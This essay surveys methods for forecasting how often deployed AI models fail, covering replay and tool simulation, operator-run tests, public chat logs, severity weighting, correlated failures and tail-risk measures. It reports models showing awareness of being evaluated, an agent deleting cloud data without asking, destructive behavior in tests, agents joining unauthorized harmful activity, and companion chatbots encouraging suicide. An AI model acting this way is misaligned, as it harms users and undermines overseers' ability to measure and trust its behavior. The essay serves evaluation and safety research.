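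The finding is encouraging for ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls the system it needs to reproduce. Operators' applications are harder to reproduce because they include retrieval systems, filters and tools that the provider doesn't run.

Changes in traffic had surprisingly little effect on the accuracy of the estimates, even though the replayed conversations dated from December and January and the real rates came from mid-March. Williams and colleagues warn that a large change in what a model can do might shift users' behavior much more.

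### The traffic that the study left out

The ChatGPT data exclude API traffic and business accounts. Most applications that operators build run through the API, so the main results contain no evidence about them. Williams and colleagues don't mention custom GPTs, so consumers' conversations with those may or may not be in the sample, and the study has no separate rates for them.

In the hypothetical month of 100 million conversations, this omission matters more than the forecasting errors. The default configuration causes 600 of the 3,900 failures. A forecast that was off by a factor of 1.5 would put that number at 400 or 900, changing the total by at most 300. The other 3,300 failures happen in applications that the forecast doesn't cover.

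### What it would take to include operators

A provider would first need permission to replay operators' conversations. For the bank's assistant, it might have to ask both the bank and its customers. Some operators would refuse, and others have contracts under which the provider keeps no text to replay.

Operators who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the small deployments that agree handle half of all small-deployment traffic and fail 5 times per 100,000 conversations, while the rest fail 15 times. The real rate for small deployments is 10, but the replay would give 5, so it would predict 750 failures a month instead of 1,500. A larger sample of willing operators wouldn't correct this. Operators who care about safety seem more likely to agree, so the replay would probably underestimate failures.

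The provider would then divide the traffic into strata and make a forecast for each. Estimating a rate of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures, which takes nearly a million conversations. The companion app has that many in a week. A small deployment with 750 a month would need more than a century, so the provider would have to pool small deployments by type.

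To replay a bank customer's question about overdrafts, the provider also needs the bank's system prompt and the fee schedule from that day. If the bank plans to rewrite its prompt for the new model, as many operators probably do, a replay with the old prompt doesn't test the configuration that customers will use. Replay can't cover new applications, because they have no past conversations.

Deployment Simulation has the new model write only one reply, continuing a conversation that the old model conducted. This could matter for companion apps. If the old model spent forty messages steering a user away from a dangerous topic, the replay can't show whether the new model would have led the user toward it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary, and long role-play may differ from ordinary ChatGPT use.

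### Simulating the tools

Applications that act through tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model using an operator's real tools might cancel a customer's card. The provider can instead use a second model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its agent, Codex. They helped the simulating model by giving it:

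- the original conversation, including what the tools had really returned;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks this way, its rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

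In this experiment, OpenAI owned the code and employed the users. For the bank, the provider would need a realistic copy of the card system, with invented customers whose records stay consistent from one tool call to the next.

A later simulation, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), was less convincing. It replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 0.76% of the original tasks. Several models had carried out the original tasks, so part of that gap may reflect differences between models. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. On tasks where neither model showed awareness of being evaluated,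 Astra also had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

The size of Astra's improvement depended heavily on how realistic the test was. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that misbehavior fell from 55.4% to 0% in a test that imitated the conditions of a known incident, but only by a factor of two or three in more realistic work settings. An evaluator who applied the first result to ordinary use would expect the misbehavior to disappear, when a third to a half of it would probably remain.

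### An operator's own simulation

Operators can run simulations themselves, without giving their conversations to a provider. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for its busiest chat-support agent in Brazil, which handles requests about cards. One model plays an invented customer, and simulated tools respond to the agent's calls, so a test can run for many turns without replaying old conversations or touching a real account.

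To check the method, Alcobaça and colleagues used four versions of an earlier card-delivery agent that had already served customers. For each version, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones, using five automated graders. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

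The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations but in only 22% of simulated ones. Customers sent at least six messages in 24% of real conversations and in more than half of simulated ones. The worst version's failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in real use, so an operator who put the simulated score into the sum would overstate that version's failures by about 27%.

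A cruder simulator did worse. Two models that played the customer and the tools without the same planning ranked the best version last.

Nubank mainly uses simulation to choose which versions to try on customers, and it works well enough for that. One version of the agent's successor did best in simulated tests because it made fewer unnecessary transfers to staff. In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old one, and satisfaction also rose sharply.

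The graders measured service quality, such as whether the agent wrongly reissued a card, so a provider couldn't add the failures they found to a total for self-harm or fraud. The tests were also far too small to measure rare harms. If 250 conversations contain no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1,200 per 100,000 conversations. Because the tools were simulated, the tests couldn't reveal faults in the bank's real systems. Operators with Nubank's resources could run larger tests using a common definition of failure and send the provider only the counts, but a student running a homework helper is unlikely to do so.

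### Public chat logs as a substitute

Outsiders don't have access to the provider's or the operator's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

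That is a good result for such old data, but it doesn't extend to agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll found a 37-fold gap in errors there, probably mostly because of a few enormous misses, since their overall averages are much lower than you would expect from that gap. The conversations they used are also a poor substitute for long sessions with a companion app, because about two-thirds of them had no more than two user messages.

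Outsiders usually can't see the model's private reasoning either, and graders use that reasoning to judge whether the model was being deceptive. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in Williams and colleagues' tests, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's version of the test, the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

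Public logs allow the same test on several companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes misbehavior, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may mostly be measuring common faults. An OpenAI judge may also favor OpenAI's models. WildChat doesn't include operators' system prompts. An outsider could add a leaked prompt before each conversation, but the users in the logs weren't talking to that application.

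### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has released some related figures, but none of those below compares a forecast with a later rate. The figure closest to a forecast across customers is for a safeguard rather than a failure. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a hidden restriction on helping to develop frontier models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic withdrew the restriction within 48 hours, which left little time to check the estimate. Still, it shows that a provider can forecast both the size of an effect and its spread across customers.

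*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, from AISTR, reports that the final version of Claude Mythos Preview attempted destructive behavior in 0.3% of cases in one of Anthropic's tests. This result doesn't show how often the model did so after release. Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use new models. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the company tried that model internally before release, partly because it often seemed to know when it was being tested. Anthropic reports that monitoring internal use also caught rare cases of misbehavior by Mythos 5.1. Such monitoring can reveal problems that a benchmark misses, but a company's employees are a poor sample of a companion app's users.

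### When the weights go out of date

Even an accurate estimate may not hold beyond the period it covers, because operators join and leave, rewrite their prompts and switch models. Each of these changes can alter the traffic, the failure rates or both.

Nubank shows how fast this can happen. It developed ten versions of its card-delivery agent in 212 days, or about one every three weeks. The four that Alcobaça and colleagues studied ran on three different OpenAI models. Nubank then used simulation to develop five versions of the agent's successor in 22 days, though some may not have reached customers. It later tested 29 setups of open-weight models and tried one of them, from the Qwen family, in place of GPT-5.2 in a live trial. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points. When an operator makes such a switch permanent, the application's later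 conversations, and any failures in them, count toward another provider's model instead of OpenAI's total.

Suppose that, three months after the invented month, some mid-size apps have left for another provider, the companion app has grown, and many small operators have copied a popular but careless system prompt:

| Group | Conversations before | Conversations now | Failures per 100,000 before | Failures per 100,000 now | Expected failures now |
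|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 60 million | 60 million | 1 | 1 | 600 |
| Companion app | 5 million | 8 million | 20 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Mid-size apps | 20 million | 16 million | 4 | 4 | 640 |
| Small deployments | 15 million | 16 million | 10 | 15 | 2,400 |
| Total | 100 million | 100 million | 3.9 | 5.24 | 5,240 |

Expected failures have risen from 3,900 to 5,240, although total traffic is the same and the default configuration hasn't changed. The increase has three parts:

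change in failures = Σ Δ*nᵢ* × *pᵢ* + Σ *nᵢ* × Δ*pᵢ* + Σ Δ*nᵢ* × Δ*pᵢ*

Δ means the change since the first estimate, and *nᵢ* and *pᵢ* are the old traffic and failure rate. Changing only the traffic adds 540 failures, changing only the failure rates adds 750, and the interaction between the two changes adds another 50.

A provider can cheaply update its traffic figures from billing records, perhaps every week. Here that would catch the 540 but miss the other 800, which come from the careless prompt. To find those, the provider has to grade new conversations. It could save money by retesting an application only when the fixed part of its system prompt changes or when it moves to another model, since both changes are visible in the requests.

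That trigger wouldn't catch a change in the users. If a video made the smuggler captain popular with lonely teenagers, the failure rate would rise even though the prompt and the model stayed the same. Grading a small random sample of conversations every week would eventually reveal the increase, at least for the busiest applications.

Frequent estimates can be hard to interpret because failure rates change even when the model stays the same. For the typical category in Williams and colleagues' data, failure rates varied more between weeks within one release than from one release to the next. Changing the model made the bigger difference only for the most variable categories. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's edits to ChatGPT's system prompt, so even the default configuration is not fixed between releases. A provider that compared one week before a release with one week after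 it could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model. It would help to compare several weeks on each side, or to replay the same conversations with both models, which holds the traffic constant.

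## When does adding up failures misstate the harm?

The weighted sum assigns the same severity to every failure of the same kind, no matter who receives it. An evaluator who uses it also assumes that two failures are exactly twice as bad as one, and that users don't switch applications when a provider repairs one. The evaluator can correct for some of these simplifications within the sum, but others require reporting a second number alongside it.

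### The same reply, a different person

Advice to skip meals for a day may be harmless to one user but badly set back another who is recovering from an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected replies from three leading models to questions about health and money. A grading model rated each reply's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user whose circumstances it was given. The same replies scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, such as those with heavy debt, isolation and chronic illness. Generic ratings could therefore be about right for most people but much too high for those most at risk. The researchers did not check the ratings against human experts, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

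*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how products treat people in a suicidal crisis. A model played six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, at two stages, first thinking about suicide without a plan and then planning it. At each stage, each character had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight public chatbot configurations, for a total of 960 conversations. A grading model flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

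| Configuration | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model and had similar rates, although one was a bully and another a therapist. The stage of the crisis mattered more. Between the thinking and planning stages, average flags per conversation rose from 6.0 to 18.0 for Replika and fell from 3.0 to 1.3 for GPT-5.5. Part of this may come from the grader, which could detect harm more easily when the danger is explicit. Six experts reviewed the flag definitions, but only the grading model applied them.

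Rates can also vary widely among vulnerable users of a single app. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) found that 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies to simulated high-risk users were harmful. The rate peaked at 62.5% in one eating-disorder scenario, but that figure comes from few replies because each scenario ran for at most 15 turns.

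An evaluator can keep the sum and split each configuration's traffic by type of user:

harm from configuration *i* = *nᵢ* × Σ *aᵢ*(*u*) × *pᵢ*(*u*) × *sᵢ*(*u*)

Here *aᵢ*(*u*) is the share of conversations with users of type *u*, and *pᵢ*(*u*) and *sᵢ*(*u*) are the failure rate and severity for those users. Suppose 1% of conversations in the invented month's companion app involve someone in crisis:

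| Users | Conversations | Failures | Severity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 50,000 | 500 | 9 | 4,500 |
| Everyone else | 4.95 million | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Total | 5 million | 1,000 | | 5,000 |

The total is the same as with a flat severity of 5 for the whole app. But if the share of users in crisis doubles to 2%, the split gives 9,495 units of harm, compared with 7,475 under the flat severity.

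Providers have some of the data for such a split. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent, 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so together they make up between 0.15% and 0.37% of weekly users. But many vulnerable people don't describe their situation. Even when Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the user to each question, the gap between the two ratings did not close. Graders therefore need to judge replies against a range of user profiles as well as realistic messages.

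### Applications on one model can fail together

A faulty update to a model can affect a bank's assistant, a homework tutor and a companion app on the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) point to that year's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had authorized, and few refused.

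Shared failures leave the expected total unchanged but widen the range of possible totals. If *X* and *Y* are the numbers of failures in two configurations, then

E(*X* + *Y*) = E(*X*) + E(*Y*)

Var(*X* + *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) + 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The covariance, which is positive when the two tend to fail together, appears only in the variance.

In the invented month, the model is expected to cause 3,900 failures. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of a fault that makes failures ten times as common, and that months without a fault have about 2,690 failures, which keeps the long-run average at 3,900. The fault could strike each configuration separately or all of them at once:

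| | Expected failures | Standard deviation, all configurations | Standard deviation, small deployments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3,900 | 62 | 39 |
| Separate faults | 3,900 | 1,590 | 41 |
| One shared fault | 3,900 | 5,280 | 2,030 |

Separate faults almost average out over 20,000 small deployments, but a shared fault doesn't, however many deployments there are. A month with a shared fault has about 26,900 failures. An evaluator could easily miss this risk, because 19 months out of 20 look normal. An evaluator who studied only one normal month would estimate the long-run average at 2,690 failures a month, which is 31% too low.

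Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) formalized this concern in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can use its own judgment or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. They prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will rationally choose the algorithm yet hire worse people, on average, than if both had used their own judgment. This can happen without any sudden fault, because the firm that hires second loses the benefit of an independent look at the candidates.

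*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) shifted the focus from firms to the people they judge. It measured how often every system fails the same person, relative to the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, which developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a small added layer than when they retrained the whole model. A system prompt changes none of the model's parameters, so applications customized this way may be closer to the added-layer case, but the experiments did not test system prompts.

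Commercial products can fail on the same inputs much more often than they would by chance. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three companies' speech recognition systems on a set of spoken commands. The systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

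Language models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In the paper's simulation of 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than weaker models from the same company.

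Some of this agreement may only mean that certain questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that most of the excess agreement shrank once they adjusted for each question's difficulty, and in some cases it turned slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, this method classifies the questions they miss as hard and finds no monoculture. An evaluator of customized applications could have the same trouble distinguishing a shared weakness from a set of difficult conversations.

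One advantage of a shared fault is that the provider can fix it everywhere at once. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers that use a common model, and adds that an insurer that switches vendors may gain nothing if both vendors build on the same model. A provider choosing which application to repair can mostly rely on expected failures, but one deciding how many staff to keep ready for emergencies also needs the range of possible outcomes.

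### Repeated failures and catastrophes

Ten harmful replies to one person may do much more damage than one harmful reply to each of ten people. If the damage to a person grew with the square of the number of failures, the first case would cause 100 units of harm and the second 10, but adding up the failures would give 10 for both.

In simulated crises, Liao, Lim and colleagues found that companion apps glorified suicide, encouraged steps toward it or gave harmful instructions in 170 of 240 planning-stage conversations. About a third of those 170 conversations contained all three. An evaluator who counts each conversation as one failure would give the worst of them the same weight as a single careless remark. A provider that can link an account's conversations could instead assign one severity rating to everything that happened to a user over a month. This would also account for harms that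 level off. For example, a fifth wrongly refused request probably adds little to the annoyance of the first four.

A single catastrophe can outweigh all routine failures. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of an event as damaging as 10 million ordinary failures. This adds the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary failures to the expected monthly harm, more than twice what all the routine failures contribute, but an evaluator would see no sign of it in 999 months out of 1,000.

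Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, describes the bad outcomes separately. At the 95% level, it is the average harm over the worst 5% of months:

| Situation | Average monthly harm | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 3,900 | 4,030 |
| A shared fault in 1 month in 20 | 3,900 | 26,900 |
| Independent failures, plus a catastrophe in 1 month in 1,000 | 13,900 | 204,000 |

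You can't tell the first two situations apart by their average harm, although one is far more dangerous. A simple percentile wouldn't reveal the catastrophe either, because in the last row 95% of months have less than about 4,000 units of harm with or without it.

If the probability of the catastrophe is correct, the average already gives it the proper weight for an evaluator who cares only about expected harm. But the 1 in 1,000 here is a guess that no ordinary test could check. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the average would fall to 4,900 and the expected shortfall to about 24,000. Expected shortfall is most useful to someone who couldn't recover from a very bad month, but it is no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate it.

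Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply expected shortfall to language models under its other name, conditional value at risk. They gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three grading models scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias (*B*), unfairness (*F*), ethical problems (*E*) and factual unreliability (*K*). They combined the scores as follows:

*H* = 1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *F*)(1 − *E*)(1 − *K*)

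*L* = −log(1 − *H*)

A reply with several serious problems gets a much higher *L* than a reply with one. Each model gets two scores, the average *L* over all prompts and the average over the worst 5%, which is about 45 prompts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a worse tail (3.782 against 3.499). Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages conceal large differences in worst-case behavior. Their results support this only weakly, because these are the only two of the eleven models that switch ranks when models are ranked by tail instead of average. The tail also consists of the worst prompts in a fixed test rather than the worst months of real use, and they don't present the scores as rates of real harm. To calculate an expected shortfall for a provider's total, an evaluator would have to simulate many possible months, including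 some with shared faults.

### Users can move to another application

Bringing the companion app's failure rate down to the default's would prevent 950 failures a month if all its users stayed. But some users want the very output that the repair blocks, and they may look for it elsewhere. If such users account for a share *d* of the prevented failures, and another application fails them *r* times as often as the old one did, then

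net reduction = 950 × (1 − *d* × *r*)

If 40% of those failures (*d* = 0.4) move to an application that gives the forbidden output half as often (*r* = 0.5), the repair prevents 760 failures instead of 950. If *d* × *r* is greater than 1, the repair increases the total number of failures.

The gaps between products are wide enough that making one chatbot safer could increase total harm by driving users to a worse one. Suppose a chatbot's rate of conversations with five or more flags improved from GPT-5.5's in the simulated crises (16.7%) to Claude Sonnet 5's (10.0%), but its stricter replies drove some users to Character.AI's "Best Friend" (85.0%). If 1,000 users in crisis had one conversation each and all stayed, the number of such conversations would fall from 167 to 100. If 100 users left, there would be 90 among those who stayed and 85 among those who left, for a total of 175. The total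 would be higher than before the change if more than about 9% of users left. The first provider's own count would still fall, because it would not include the failures on another company's model.

Nobody appears to have measured how many users switch to another application when one is restricted, for example after X restricted Grok's public image feature. The number probably depends on the type of failure. People who want sexual images of a classmate may try several applications, but people don't go looking for fabricated facts, so nearly all the harm prevented by fixing that failure in one application should stay prevented.

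People can also reduce harm by switching systems. Toups and colleagues point out that when one system fails someone, they can often turn to another, as a patient seeks a second opinion. This doesn't help when every available system fails the same person.

### A low total can hide a high rate in one group

Suppose 1 million of the 100 million conversations in the invented month are in a language that the model handles badly, and these fail 90 times per 100,000. The other 99 million fail about 3 times per 100,000. Together they produce about 900 + 3,000 = 3,900 failures, so the traffic-weighted rate is still 3.9 per 100,000, although speakers of that language face about thirty times the risk that other users do.

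Bommasani and colleagues describe three ways to weight groups. In this example, weighting by frequency gives 3.9 per 100,000, weighting the two groups equally gives 46.5, and counting only the worst-off group gives 90. They warn that the frequency-weighted figure can obscure what happens to minorities.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found such a gap in a hiring test. They showed ten models pairs of applicants for jobs in 76 occupations and varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. The overall rate of systemic exclusion was 17.3%. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups, and averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

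Not all of this exclusion is a failure. The same models excluded only 5.6% of applicants before the developers' final stages of training. The rate rose mostly because the models got better at recognizing the stronger applicant, and so agreed more often. The difference between age groups is harder to justify, because the experiment changed nothing about those applicants' skills. Averages can also improve while some people become worse off. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Peng and Garg showing that a shared algorithm can help applicants find suitable matches while making outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals.

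### A ceiling for each configuration, or the total alone?

A provider could respond by setting a maximum failure rate for every configuration, as well as tracking the total. The main argument for a limit is that users of a dangerous application gain nothing from the safety of the others. A limit also reduces the harm if an application suddenly grows. An application that fails in a tenth of its 100 monthly conversations adds only ten failures to the 3,900, so a provider that ranks repairs by their effect on the total would put off fixing it. If its traffic then grew a thousandfold, it would cause 10,000 failures a month.

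The argument for using the total alone is that time and money are limited, and the resources a provider spends bringing a tiny application under the ceiling could prevent more failures elsewhere. For most configurations, the provider couldn't check compliance. By the rule of three, showing that an application fails less than 10 times per 100,000 conversations takes 30,000 conversations without a failure, which is 40 months of traffic for a typical small deployment. An operator could also get under a ceiling by adding harmless conversations, without making the dangerous ones safer.

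Abhishek and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by excluding any model whose tail score exceeds a set tolerance, whatever its average. A tolerance of 3.6 would exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Gemini 1.5 Pro. A provider could apply a similar rule to configurations by setting limits only for the most serious failures, such as encouraging suicide, and ranking all other repairs by the harm they prevent. This seems better than either approach alone. One confirmed serious failure is reason enough to examine an application, so the provider can act without waiting for 40 months of traffic. It also doesn't have to pursue thousands of small operators over minor errors.

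### What would have happened without the model?

The sum counts the failures that happen when people use a model, which is not the same as the difference the model makes:

net harm = harm with the model − harm without it

OpenAI notes that mental health symptoms and emotional distress exist in every human society, so many users in crisis would be in crisis even without ChatGPT. In the invented companion app, 500 of the 50,000 conversations with such users go wrong. Some of those people might have received equally bad advice from a forum or a friend. If 1% of the other 49,500 conversations led someone to help that they would not have found otherwise, the app would have helped 495 people and failed 500. The expected number of failures is the same whether or not the app helped anyone. Many people would object to subtracting the people helped from the people harmed, so it is better to report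 the two numbers separately.

Hiring is one of the few areas with a measured human baseline. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with a method from an earlier field experiment on 108 large American companies. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while the models from 2024 or later favored women by up to 5.80 points or showed no gap. A company that replaced an older screening system with a newer model might therefore end up with an equally large bias against different people. Subtracting one gap from the other would then show no change.

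The baseline also affects how worrying shared failures are. Bommasani and colleagues report that 21% of firms in the field experiment accounted for 46% of the racial bias, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could often do better at another. If all the firms adopted one model, that variation could disappear. But human decisions aren't always so varied. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' successes and failures in diagnosing skin disease coincided more than models' did. Only the models' results became more alike on images of darker skin.

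A provider deciding which application to repair often doesn't need a baseline, because it is comparing two versions of the same product. A regulator deciding whether to ban companion apps does need one, because lonely users would turn to something else. The most direct way to estimate it would be to give an app to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare outcomes in the two halves. For an outcome as rare as suicide, such a trial would need an enormous number of people and would raise serious ethical problems.
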